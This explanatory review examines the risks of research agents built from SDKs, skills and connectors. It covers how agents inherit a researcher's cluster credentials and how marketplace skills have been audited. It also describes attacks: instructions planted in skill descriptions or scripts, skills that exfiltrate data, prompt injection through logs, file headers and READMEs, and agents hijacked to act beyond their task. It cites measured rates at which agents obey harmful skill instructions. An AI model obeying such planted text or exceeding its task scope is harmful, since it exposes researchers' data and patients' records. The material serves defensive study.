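# Delegating scientific work to agent toolkits: the risks of open agent frameworks with broad tool and file access

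## How a research agent is built from an SDK, skills and connectors

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Programmers adopted agents first, but scientists now use them for literature searches, data analysis, jobs on computing clusters and, in some laboratories, operating instruments. Most scientists don't write an agent from scratch. They start with a general-purpose agent SDK (software development kit, also called an agent framework), which runs the loop and gives the model tools such as a command line, file access and web access, and they extend it with add-ons made for research. The agent usually works on the researcher's own files, under the researcher's own account. This is convenient, but it means the agent can destroy data, follow a stranger's instructions or send confidential material out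 of the laboratory without anyone there intending harm.

### A failed job and the loop that investigates it

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student finds in the morning that an overnight analysis on a university's shared cluster has failed. The data come from single-cell sequencing, which measures gene activity separately in each of many thousands of cells. The student asks an agent on a laptop to find out what went wrong. Because the student also helps with another project, the same cluster account can read the genomes and clinical records of a patient cohort, which are unrelated to the failed job. These are controlled-access data, meaning that the patients consented to certain uses and a committee approved named researchers for a stated purpose.

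The agent begins with its context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. The framework assembles this from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the student's request. The model reads the context and produces more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case, the call might use the command line to list the account's recent jobs. The model can't run the command itself, so the framework extracts the call from the text, checks it against any permission rules in force, may ask the student for approval, and runs it. The framework then adds the output (a job number, a time, the word "failed") to the end of the context. The model reads the whole context again and produces another call, this time to open the job's log. The log ends with an error because the program could not find the sample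 sheet, a table that lists which cells came from which tissue. The loop continues until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

In their critical review of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) trace this pattern to early methods such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and observations. They consider the loop far easier to draw than to validate. In a single turn, the model has to use text alone to pick a sensible subgoal, fill in the right arguments, notice when an observation is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason. The student's request and the contents of the log are in the same context, and no hard barrier prevents the model from mistaking one for the other.

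### What each layer adds

Zhu and Cai write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software around the model, which includes prompts, memory, tool definitions, retries and the handling of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act as a user). E is the environment in which actions have effects, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Their evidence for treating these as one system includes SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers gave the model commands and feedback made for it. It repaired 12.5% of a set of real software faults on the first attempt. That figure is long out of date, but redesigning the interface can still change what the same model accomplishes, so a score applies to the whole configuration and not to the model alone.

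The same separation matters for risk because a model's competence does not determine what it is allowed to do. A laboratory can give a weak model broad credentials. In the systems that Zhu and Cai reviewed, the evidence that agents could reach more tools was more convincing than the evidence that anyone could verify, authorise or undo what the agents did with them.

In a research toolkit, the model provides general knowledge and judgement, and the SDK turns its text into actions. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that gives the agent a method for a task such as clustering cells or diagnosing a job on a computing cluster. A connector links the agent to an outside database, tool or instrument, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* likens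 connectors to a professional kitchen and skills to the recipes, although a skill, unlike a recipe, can also include programs for the agent to run.

Anthropic's *Connectors and skills* notes that many public databases work without a connector, because the code an agent writes can reach websites directly. An agent with a command line and a network connection can do much of what a connector does, though less tidily.

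Remote computing lets the agent run jobs on machines other than the user's laptop. Anthropic's *Remote compute clusters* describes how this works in the Claude Science app. The user adds a machine that already accepts logins over SSH, the standard protocol for remote access. The app checks the machine's processors, memory and software and saves the results as notes, which the agent reads before its first job and updates as it works. If the machine has Slurm, a widely used program that queues jobs on a cluster, the agent proposes a job, and the user sees and approves the command and script. The app then copies the script and its inputs to the cluster, submits the job and fetches the outputs. Jobs continue if the connection drops, and the default limit is 100 jobs at once.

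### How a skill loads in stages

Every skill contains a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and the instructions. A skill may also include separate directories for scripts, reference documents and templates. Reading all of this for every installed skill would fill the agent's context before it began any work, so the framework loads the material in stages.

At the start of each session, only the skills' names and descriptions go into the context. Tessl's *science-skills*, a registry listing, reproduces the description of a skill that fetches predicted protein structures from the AlphaFold database. According to the description, the model should use the skill when the user supplies an accession number from UniProt, the main catalogue of proteins, and should first ask for that number when the user has only a gene or protein name. The description therefore contains instructions,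 which are in the context even when a session has nothing to do with proteins.

When a request fits a skill's description, the full text of SKILL.md enters the context, along with any reference documents it points to. The agent can then run the skill's scripts from the command line and read their output without loading the code into the context. *Security in the Science Agent Era*, a guide from K-Dense, a company that maintains a large collection of scientific skills, uses a phrase from Anthropic's documentation to describe these scripts as "executed, not loaded".

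The student's agent might have a cluster skill whose description mentions failed Slurm jobs, so the student's request triggers it. The skill's instructions direct the agent to run a diagnostic script with the job's number, and the script returns a ten-line summary. The script parses the scheduler's records the same way every time, which code improvised by a model may not, and it uses almost no context. But it runs under the student's account without the student or the model necessarily having read it, which is enough for an unsafe skill to do harm. The skill's folder may not even contain the whole program. The skills in Google DeepMind's collection import a shared Python package that, according to its *Science Skills Common*, installs automatically on first use.

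### Three toolkits

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with over 60 skills and connectors for genomics, single-cell analysis, protein structure and chemistry. It can start other agents and pass work to specialists that the user has defined, while a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. The connectors give access to public databases such as UniProt, ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and GEO (gene activity). The skills cover scientific models, including AlphaFold2 for protein structure and scGPT for single-cell data, and users can import more skills from GitHub or have the agent turn a finished session into a new skill. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Science* listed physics, engineering and the social sciences among the supported fields. According to Anthropic's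 *Run on remote Linux server*, the company is moving Claude Science into Claude itself and no longer offers the standalone app described here for download.

Google DeepMind's Science Skills, released in May 2026, is a bundle of skills with no application of its own. According to Kohli and Matias in *Gemini for Science*, it gives agents access to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database and AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants. Google recommends using it in Antigravity, the company's own agent platform, but Google DeepMind's *science-skills* explains that one typed command installs it for other agents. In June, the registry skills.sh counted 38 skills in the bundle, but one of these is the shared Python package, not a skill.

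K-Dense has the biggest collection, Scientific Agent Skills. It held 133 skills when the company wrote its security guide and 163 by August 2026, with over 100 databases. K-Dense says more than 175,000 scientists use it and estimates that a typical laboratory needs about fifteen of the skills. According to ColaOS's *Scientific Agent Skills*, a copy of the project's own description, more than 70 of the skills are guides to Python packages, such as Scanpy for single-cell analysis. Nine others link the agent to systems where laboratories keep their work, such as Benchling (electronic notebooks), DNAnexus (genomic data in the cloud) and OMERO (microscope images).

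Claude Science's built-in connectors are read-only, so a mistaken query doesn't change the database, and nearly all of them work without an account or key. A link to Benchling, by contrast, requires a credential and gives the agent access to unpublished data.

### Why scientists want them

Research agents appeal to scientists mostly because they reduce tedious work. A biologist may have to search dozens of databases, each with its own query language, and then wait for a computing cluster. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that Claude Science had cut the time for certain genetic analyses of brain tumours to about a tenth. Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute built a pipeline of about 20 custom skills for writing long literature reviews. The team used to take up to two years to write one such review, and Lecoq now has about ten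 reviews. Kohli and Matias report that a Google team completed in minutes an analysis that normally takes hours, and that it suggested how mutations in the gene AK2 might cause a rare disease.

All of this comes from the sellers or from users they chose to feature. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, interviewed Francis, Lecoq and a third scientist for a magazine and heard similar accounts, but with more complaints. The reviews contained occasional mistakes, so people had to check them carefully. The agent could not access paywalled papers, and Lecoq thought it still had to learn to question its data. All three planned to keep using it.

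Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives a more interesting reason. Language models already hold a great deal of explicit science, the kind found in papers and textbooks. They lack tacit knowledge, such as how to coax a cell line into growing or get a simulation to run well, which people learn over years of failure. Until recently, a scientist could convey this to an AI tool only through long prompts, purpose-built software or retraining. A skill makes some of it portable, often in a plain text file that others can copy. This is useful even though a skill carries only what its author managed to articulate, and that knowledge is arguably no longer tacit once written down. Harvard University runs a shared collection of skills that anyone there can add to, and each new skill is immediately available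 to every researcher who installs it. To install one, a researcher asks the agent to download the file.

A skill folder that lets others reuse a laboratory's method also passes on any bad habits, along with the laboratory's assumptions about where files are stored and what is safe to delete.

Agents also let scientists with little training in programming, of whom there are many, as Google DeepMind notes, build tools they could not build before. They can now describe a tool in ordinary language and get working code within minutes. These scientists perhaps have the most to gain from agents, but they are also the least able to understand a command before approving it.

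### Why the agent has its user's access

A program normally runs with the operating system permissions of the account that started it. An agent framework is a program, so it can open whatever its user can open unless somebody restricts it.

Claude Science logs in to a remote cluster with the user's existing SSH settings and key, so it acts there under the user's account. It installs nothing on the cluster. On the laptop, the agent's code runs by default in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files it can touch and the network hosts it can reach. Anthropic states that remote jobs run outside the sandbox and can access everything the account can read and write on the cluster.

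Computing centres are already setting this up. NERSC's *Claude Code*, for users of a supercomputing centre in California, describes a setup in which the agent's session runs on a login node (the shared machine through which people enter a cluster) with access to its files and tools. Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* documents a ready-made launcher for a cluster in Prague. Its connectors inspect the queue, diagnose jobs and read their logs, which is almost exactly what the student needed, and the university warns users that it runs without the sandbox. Some skills also encourage the agent to use all the access it has. Playbooks' *CURC HPC Cluster Access (CU Boulder Alpine)*, one person's skill for the Alpine cluster in Colorado, describes the model as having full SSH access and says it "can do everything a human researcher can do". This is one small project and doesn't show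 how common such wording is, but the wording accurately describes the access an SSH key gives.

Giving the agent a narrower account is difficult because clusters issue accounts to people, and setting up a second one with fewer rights takes an administrator's time. It is also hard to limit access for diagnosis in advance, since nobody knows which file will turn out to matter. The broad account wasn't a problem while only the student used it. The student remembers signing a data-use agreement, knows which folders belong to which project, and could lose their degree for misusing the data. The file system records none of this, only that the account belongs to a group that may read the cohort, so the agent gets the student's access without the knowledge that kept it safe.

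Programmers' agents inherit access too, and software companies have live customer databases that nobody should touch, but the risk is much greater in a laboratory. Most code is in version control, where a programmer can reverse a bad change in a minute. K-Dense lists what a laboratory could lose: a set of genomes that took two years of obtaining consent to assemble, the output of a three-day run on graphics processors, and an access token tied to one ethics approval. A backup, if one exists, can restore deleted files, but it can't repair a breach of consent, because nobody can reverse the disclosure of a patient's record to a model provider or an outside server.

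Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* notes that coding agents connecting directly to the university's cluster run their commands on a shared login node. A careless search through millions of files there slows the machine for everyone logged in, so the university offers a setting that sends the commands to a separate compute node. When an agent controls instruments, its commands can permanently change physical material, for example by thawing a biopsy. Zhu and Cai observe that such systems add sensing errors, wear and consequences that can't always be reversed.

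### What the student's agent can reach

A task scope is the set of files, tools and actions that an assigned task needs. The failed job has a small task scope, but the account it runs under permits much more.

| | What the task needs | What the account also permits |
|---|---|---|
| **Read** | The scheduler's record of the job, its log, its script and its input folder | The rest of the home directory, including any keys saved there; the laboratory's shared folders; the patient cohort |
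| **Change** | Nothing, or a corrected copy of the script | The student's earlier results; shared files that the group can edit; the job queue; settings that take effect at every login |
| **Contact** | The cluster, and the company that runs the model | Any outside host that the cluster's firewall lets users reach; services that accept a saved key; other machines that accept the same SSH key |

A user's home directory often contains saved keys. Google DeepMind suggests that Science Skills users who set up their own keys append them to a plain text file in that directory, where any program running as the user can normally read them. Claude Science encrypts the credentials it stores.

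The agent can reach less on the laptop because of the sandbox. Claude Science is designed to keep the agent's code out of the home directory, except for folders that the user has granted and some that the app needs. But according to Anthropic's *Core concepts*, code in one session can read the saved outputs of all the user's projects and the stored tool results of all earlier sessions. If the student once used the app on the cohort, the agent investigating the failed job may be able to read traces of that data.

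The task also needs the model's provider, which is easy to overlook. Each request to the model includes the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, this includes the contents of files the agent has read, the output of commands and the results from connectors. Anthropic tells customers to keep protected health information out of Claude Science. An agent looking for the missing sample sheet might sensibly search the disk for a file with a similar name, and may find one in the cohort's directory. If it opens that file to compare the column headings, which the file system allows but the data-use agreement prohibits, the next request sends the first rows of patient data to the provider.

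## What an installed skill can do, and how often skills are unsafe

Once a researcher installs a skill, its author, often a stranger, helps decide what the agent does with the researcher's access. Software engineers call this a supply-chain risk because the danger comes inside a component that the user chose to install. Scientists already accept some of this risk with every Python package they download, but a skill's text goes to the model as well as to the computer. A person copying commands from a tutorial might question one that contacts an unknown server, but K-Dense warns that an agent following a skill typically won't, unless its settings force it to ask for confirmation.

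### Where harm can enter a skill

Because a skill's description is in the context of every session, a malicious author can use it to give an instruction unrelated to the skill's purpose, such as keeping a copy of everything the user enters. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested how much this helps an attacker. They planted harmful instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. Three models carried out the harmful instructions in 46.8% of cases on average when the instructions appeared only in the body of SKILL.md, and in 64.5% when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the description.

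The body of SKILL.md is hard to defend because it consists of instructions. Most protections against prompt injection (text that an agent reads while working and follows as if it came from the user) rely on the model ignoring any instructions in data, such as an e-mail. With a skill, the model has to determine which instructions serve the user. One test skill, for making presentations, tells the agent to back up every edited file to a central server, which is good practice in a company that runs such a server but theft elsewhere. Depending on the model, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of these ambiguous instructions. They carried out a smaller share of the instructions that are harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's documents and deleting the originals, but the rate still ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

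Reference files can keep an instruction hidden for longer than SKILL.md can. K-Dense gives the example of a skill with a clean SKILL.md and a hidden instruction in its notes on clinical reporting. The instruction would take effect the first time a clinician asked for a report. Scripts can hide harmful content even better, because the agent can run them without reading them. Schmotz and colleagues found that ambiguous attacks succeeded in 71.8% of cases when the harmful part was in a script and in 53.8% when it was in plain text. Even so, *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied attacks through instructions rather than bundled scripts.

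Many skills also bring in software from elsewhere. A skill may install a package whose name differs by one letter from a well-known one, or an old version with a published security flaw. It may also fetch code or instructions from an outside address each time it runs. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, an audit by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw, fetch content this way. One of these skills runs unsupervised every few hours and downloads its instructions again each time, so its operator could redirect every user's agent at once without changing the published folder that a reviewer had approved.

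Updates can also make an installed skill unsafe. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, a command that updates all installed skills will install the attacker's version. K-Dense notes that people rarely reread a skill's description after installing it, so they can easily miss a one-line change that adds a step reporting usage to an outside server.

Two skills that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes how one skill can leave its output in the agent's context or working folder, where another picks it up. A skill that reads clinical tables and a skill that publishes figures along with their source data might each pass review, but an agent with both could publish the clinical tables.

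### Malicious skills and careless ones

Some skill authors intend harm. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills, including a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's machine and an e-mail skill that secretly copied every message to a third party. Most ran code from an outside server, and most of those also tried to collect passwords and keys. A smaller group tried to take control of the agent by overriding its instructions. The researchers counted 632 harmful elements in these skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, so a conventional malware scanner that looks only at code would miss most of them.

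Other skill authors are merely careless. K-Dense imagines a skill that ends each run by emptying a folder called "scratch" in the user's home directory. The folder holds disposable files on the author's machine, but on a collaborator's cluster it holds the last month of simulation output, which the agent deletes as instructed. Real cases are often subtler. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for reading e-books that sends excerpts to a language model, receives a small program in return and runs it with the user's full access. The skill's author intended every step, but anyone who can put text in a book can influence what code runs on the reader's computer.

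It isn't always clear what a skill's author intended. In another of K-Dense's scenarios, a skill that writes clinical reports also sends a de-identified patient identifier to a "quality dashboard" run by the skill's author. The author may see this as ordinary usage statistics, but the hospital would see it as an unapproved disclosure. Auditors have to put such a skill in one category, and they will choose different ones.

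A skill author's good reputation protects a laboratory much better from malice than from carelessness, because an honest author can still be wrong about what is in the scratch folder.

### What the audits counted as unsafe

Published rates of unsafe skills run from well under 1% to more than a third. They measure different things.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that gather skills from public code repositories without reviewing them. They removed duplicates, very short files and skills in other languages, which left 31,132. Automated scanners picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model then classified 8,126 of them as vulnerable, or 26.1% of the total. They checked the method against 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. In that sample, 86.7% of the skills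 the method flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. They estimate that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

The study's definition of a vulnerability is very broad. It includes code written to steal, insecure code written in good faith, and practices that could lead to harm, such as not specifying which version of a package the skill needs. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern that the researchers considered strongly suggestive of malice.

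Several of the same researchers then looked for skills that behaved maliciously. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and recorded what it read, changed and contacted. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two reviewers working independently confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

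This figure is a lower bound, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and code that waits for a certain date or input would have done nothing. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed suspicious skills and judged 1.9% to be attacks the test had missed. If the same share holds for all the unconfirmed skills, the total would be about 235 instead of 157. Most of the others in the sample contained code that the test had never triggered, so the total is more uncertain than this correction suggests.

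Snyk audited 3,984 skills in February 2026, nearly all from ClawHub. Its scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%), and human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. In all, 1,467 skills had a security flaw of some severity, though the title of the company's original announcement (Snyk, 2026) describes these as malicious payloads. *ClawdPwned*, a smaller audit of ClawHub, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556.

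Li and colleagues looked for flaws caused by carelessness rather than malice in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They reviewed by hand all 3,428 cases that their four main detectors flagged and confirmed flaws in 381 skills.

| Audit | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two open marketplaces | Malicious code, insecure code or a risky habit, as judged by software | 26.1% |
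| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | A critical finding from a scanner | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same | Malice confirmed by people | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub | Likely malice | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 from ClawHub | A careless flaw confirmed by people | 0.8% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two open marketplaces | Malice seen in a test run and confirmed by people | 0.16% |

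Much of the spread comes from the standard of evidence. On the same two marketplaces, the rate is 26.1% when researchers count risky patterns and 0.16% when they count observed attacks. The rate also depends on the marketplace. Malicious skills were about twelve times as common on ClawHub as on the other two, and although the methods differed, two separate audits of ClawHub found nearly the same rate. According to Snyk, publishing there at the time required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Timing also matters because some malicious skills disappear before anyone counts them. Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped 7,353 skills because their repositories no longer existed.

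None of these audits specifically sampled scientific skills. They indicate what a researcher might get from an open marketplace, but are a poor guide to the contents of a science toolkit from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or K-Dense.

### How agents handle a skill that is unsafe

An unsafe skill does no harm if the agent notices the problem and works around it. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. It selected 263 risky skills from 175,891 real ones. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious, and 124 were acceptable only if the user had authorised what they do. It paired each skill with a harmless task that would naturally call for it, a simulated home directory with fake credentials, and a safe way to finish the task.

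The team tested 15 combinations of model and agent framework. The safest, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, still acted unsafely in 45 of the 263 cases (17.1%). The worst, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 52.9%. These percentages apply only to skills selected for being dangerous, not to ordinary tasks. However, every agent had been told in advance to put the user's goals above the skill's instructions and to consider that the user might not know of hidden risks, and many agents in laboratories have no such reminder. The models all date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

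Agents were worse at judging whether an action was authorised than at recognising obvious malice. On average they acted unsafely with 22.0% of the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of the context-dependent ones. Skills that quietly widened the agent's permissions succeeded half the time. These results are discouraging for laboratories, where the most likely problem is a plausible instruction that breaks a data-use agreement the agent has never seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the danger in 72.6% of cases, but in some of those cases it went ahead anyway or had already acted.

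The researchers also wrote a guard skill that teaches an agent what to look for. When the agent could choose whether to consult the guard in its skills folder, Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate fell only from 20.5% to 16.4%, because an agent that hasn't noticed a danger has no reason to look for help with it. Loading the guard before every task lowered the rate to 7.2%. But on a separate set of 40 harmless skills, agents with the guard loaded were needlessly obstructive 22.5% of the time on average across the models tested. Scientists will probably turn the guard off if it obstructs legitimate skills that often.

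### What K-Dense found in its own library

K-Dense scans its scientific skill library with Cisco's Skill Scanner and publishes the results, as its newsletter of 17 April 2026 announced. The scanner traces what a skill's Python scripts do with files and network connections, and can also use a language model to look for suspicious instructions. According to K-Dense's *Security Scan Report* (2026), a scan on 10 April covered 134 skills and produced 836 findings, 32 of them critical and 50 high. The scanner rated 34 of the skills unsafe and the other 100 safe.

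The 34 skills flagged as unsafe include guides to seaborn, which draws charts, SymPy, which does algebra, and Polars, which handles tables. They may not all be dangerous, because the results seem to depend partly on how the scanner is set up. In May, a review on the website Gearscope reported that 107 of 138 skills were failing the next scan. The library had gained only a few skills in six weeks, so it is much more likely that the scanner or its settings had changed than that contributors had ruined dozens of existing skills.

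A finding shows only that some text or code matched a rule or that a language model rated it as risky. The author may not have meant harm, the code may never run, and an attacker may not be able to exploit it. For example, an alert on skills.sh lists K-Dense's skill for Biomni, a biomedical research agent, under "malware" with high severity, but the alert's explanation describes the skill as "high-risk but not clearly malicious". The skill was flagged because it lets an agent run code with full access to the system, which is what people install it for.

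How reliable a scanner's warning is depends on what the scanner was looking for. Li and colleagues checked their own scanner's warnings by hand and upheld 95% of those about one kind of unsafe installation command, 37% of those about exploitable code, and only 5% of those about skills that display credentials. They also found that about half of the skills with identifiable dependencies relied on a package version with a known flaw, but that input from an agent could reach the flaw in only 3% of those skills. K-Dense's description of a bad scan result as "a very strong signal" seems too generous, given that three quarters of its own library fails. A laboratory would do better to treat each finding as a reason to read the skill more closely.

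A clean result proves less still. The scratch-folder skill could pass a scan, because its fault lies in the arrangement of somebody else's disk.

### The chance of installing a malicious skill

The confirmed counts allow a rough estimate of the risk of installing several skills. Suppose each skill has the same probability p of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that all n skills are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 157 malicious skills in 98,380, p is about 0.0016. The chance of at least one malicious skill is then about 2.4% for the fifteen skills that K-Dense thinks a typical laboratory needs, and about 19% for all 134 skills in the April scan.

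The answer depends heavily on p. At the rate Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, the same formula gives 25% for fifteen skills and 92% for 134. Both sets of numbers are for someone who picks skills at random from an open marketplace, which a sensible laboratory would not do.

A curated library should be much safer than an open marketplace. K-Dense reviews contributions before accepting them and could lose business if it distributed a malicious skill, whereas a malicious publisher on an open marketplace can return under another name. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, which is consistent with users and maintainers helping to remove the worst skills. But popularity is only weak protection, because Snyk also saw malicious skills with large download counts and warns that publishers can inflate those counts.

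The assumption of independence is also wrong. A single actor, imitating well-known brands from a template, produced 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, or about 85 of them. Snyk traced more than 40 skills to one account. Because malicious skills come in batches, a laboratory's risk depends more on how many publishers it trusts than on how many skills it installs. Installing all 134 skills from K-Dense is close to taking a single risk, that the company's review process or account security will fail. That risk is far lower than 19% suggests, but such a failure could make every skill malicious in the same update.

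Careless flaws also cluster, because skill authors copy each other's work and reuse their own. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub. One author had copied the same list of outdated packages into 40 skills, and that list accounted for most of the cases in which a skill required one exact, vulnerable version of a Python package.

### Flaws in the framework itself

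Even safe skills run on software that may itself have flaws. In June 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed flaws in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Every agent a laboratory builds on the framework has such flaws until the laboratory updates the framework.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a weakness in the framework can look like a weakness in the skill. They gave an agent 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for exploitable code, along with outside material containing a hidden command. The agent ran the hidden command with 97 of the skills. In 95 of these cases, the command ran before the skill started, so the skill played no part. The agent had copied the attacker's text into a command line, where certain punctuation causes another command to run first. More than half of the 97 skills had no exploitable code.

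The researchers then repeated the 97 cases, replacing the agent's full command line with a tool that takes a program's name and its inputs separately and never interprets the inputs as commands. The attack worked with 10 skills, compared with 92 when they reran the test with the ordinary command line. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the success rate means little for current systems. The comparison is still informative because one change to the framework stopped most of the attacks without anyone editing a skill.

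### Reading, scanning, pinning and installing less

Reading a skill before installing it catches problems that no other check can. For example, only someone who knows the laboratory can see that a clean-up step will delete real data. The warning signs are contact with outside servers, unfamiliar packages, access to files that hold keys, deletions, and any instruction to hide something from the user. K-Dense estimates that reading a skill takes five to ten minutes, provided the reader opens every script and reference file as well as SKILL.md. Fifteen skills would therefore take 1.25 to 2.5 hours, and 134 would take about 11 to 22. Scientists who can't program can't do this reading alone, so it makes sense for one competent person to do it for the whole group.

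Scanners will catch crude attacks, but a determined attacker can run a published scanner privately and revise a malicious skill until it passes. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports getting malicious test skills past five scanners, including Cisco's and the one used by the skill marketplace ClawHub. Three of the four test skills took less than an hour to devise. *SkillJect* (2026) tested four scanners on poisoned skills and found accuracies from 53.1% to 65.0%, with Cisco's at 63.8%. After ClawHub began screening its skills, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious ones that the screening had not blocked.

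Language models are better screeners in some respects. In *Skill-Inject*, models asked to vet skills approved 88% to 99% of the clean ones and rejected most of the poisoned ones. But most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the organisation had explicitly authorised, so a laboratory with its own servers and backup rules can expect false alarms.

Version pinning means installing one fixed version of a skill and keeping it until somebody decides to change it. K-Dense recommends always pinning, because its standard installation command otherwise fetches the newest version. Pinning prevents silent updates and lets a scientist say which version of a method produced a result. Pinning to a commit, which identifies one exact state of the files, is stronger than pinning to a release label, because a maintainer can later point the label to different files.

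Pinning has two limits. It covers only the skill's own folder, so a skill that downloads instructions or packages when it runs can still change after it is pinned. It also preserves any flaws present at installation, which are common. Among ClawHub skills that relied on a vulnerable package, 78.3% had at least one flaw that was already public when the skill was published, and a fixed version of the package nearly always existed. Six months later, skill authors had fixed only 1.7% of the problems. Li and colleagues also cite research on ordinary software in which leaving versions unpinned reduced the number of outdated and vulnerable packages. The sensible compromise is to pin skills, then review and update them on a schedule, though this takes more work than pinning alone or updating automatically.

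Installing fewer skills makes these risks manageable. K-Dense advises this, but its own application, described in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), copies the entire library of 163 skills into each new project and keeps it up to date. Users have to switch off the ones they don't want. Having everything installed is convenient for beginners who don't yet know which skills to choose. But by the measurements in K-Dense's paper on the library, the skill descriptions fill 7.1% of a 200,000-token context window before the scientist has asked for anything. The bigger problem is the number of combinations. Fifteen skills form 105 pairs, which one person could at least think through, while 163 form more than 13,000.

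## How files and logs can redirect an agent that holds a researcher's credentials

An agent can follow a stranger's instructions even if the laboratory has read every line of every skill it installs, because the agent also reads logs, data files and web pages that strangers helped to write. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker only leaves text where an agent may come across it, without contacting the agent or the scientist. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that the attacker can't control whether or when an agent comes across the text.

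### Why the agent can't ignore what it reads

An agent that ignored every suggestion in what it reads would be safe from this attack but of little use. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that papers, datasets and code repositories are the material a research agent works on. The student's agent has to read the log to find out why the job failed. If a line in the log gives a new location for the missing sample sheet, that suggestion comes from an unknown author, but it may be correct.

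Getting text into a log takes no special access. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) explains that error messages typically include the input that caused the error, so anyone who supplies the input can write to the log. In a laboratory, the input may come from a public archive. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction hidden in the header of a file in FITS, a common format for astronomical images.

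Web pages can carry such text too, and just reading the page can redirect an agent. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a large survey of real web pages in which most of the injected instructions were invisible to human readers.

On computing clusters, though, downloading code may be a greater danger than web search. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, monitored Harvard University's cluster for almost four weeks in July 2026. People running coding agents made up 19.5% of the users observed and submitted 55.8% of the jobs. Of these agent users, 58.1% fetched code from a code host or package registry, while 15.6% ran a web search. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an injection is most likely to arrive in a README, an issue report, a code comment or a setup script. Like skills, these are hard to defend because they are expected to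 contain instructions.

### An agent with valid credentials and somebody else's task

In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, the computer scientist Jie Li (2026) describes how a "hijacked authorized agent" behaves on a cluster. Something the agent read while working has led it outside its assigned task, although the user's account and the agent's settings permit each action. The attacker steals no password and gains no extra privileges. The agent issues every command with the user's real credentials, even though the sequence of commands no longer serves the user.

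Li makes strict assumptions: the user starts the agent deliberately, for a specific task, and has set up its access correctly. Li also assumes that the scheduler, the cluster's control software and any monitoring are trustworthy. The attacker has no administrator access, hasn't altered the model, and can only influence what the agent reads, runs or receives. Li insists on this last limit because an attack by someone who had already broken into the file system would be an ordinary security failure and would show nothing new about agents.

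That leaves the attacker five ways to reach the agent. They could alter a scientific file, such as a simulation log, a metadata field or a README. They could influence what the scheduler and its helper scripts print about a job. They could control a tool's output, or just its description, which the agent reads before deciding whether to use the tool. They could write to a scratch folder or cache that many users share. Or they could take over another agent that sends this one messages and files.

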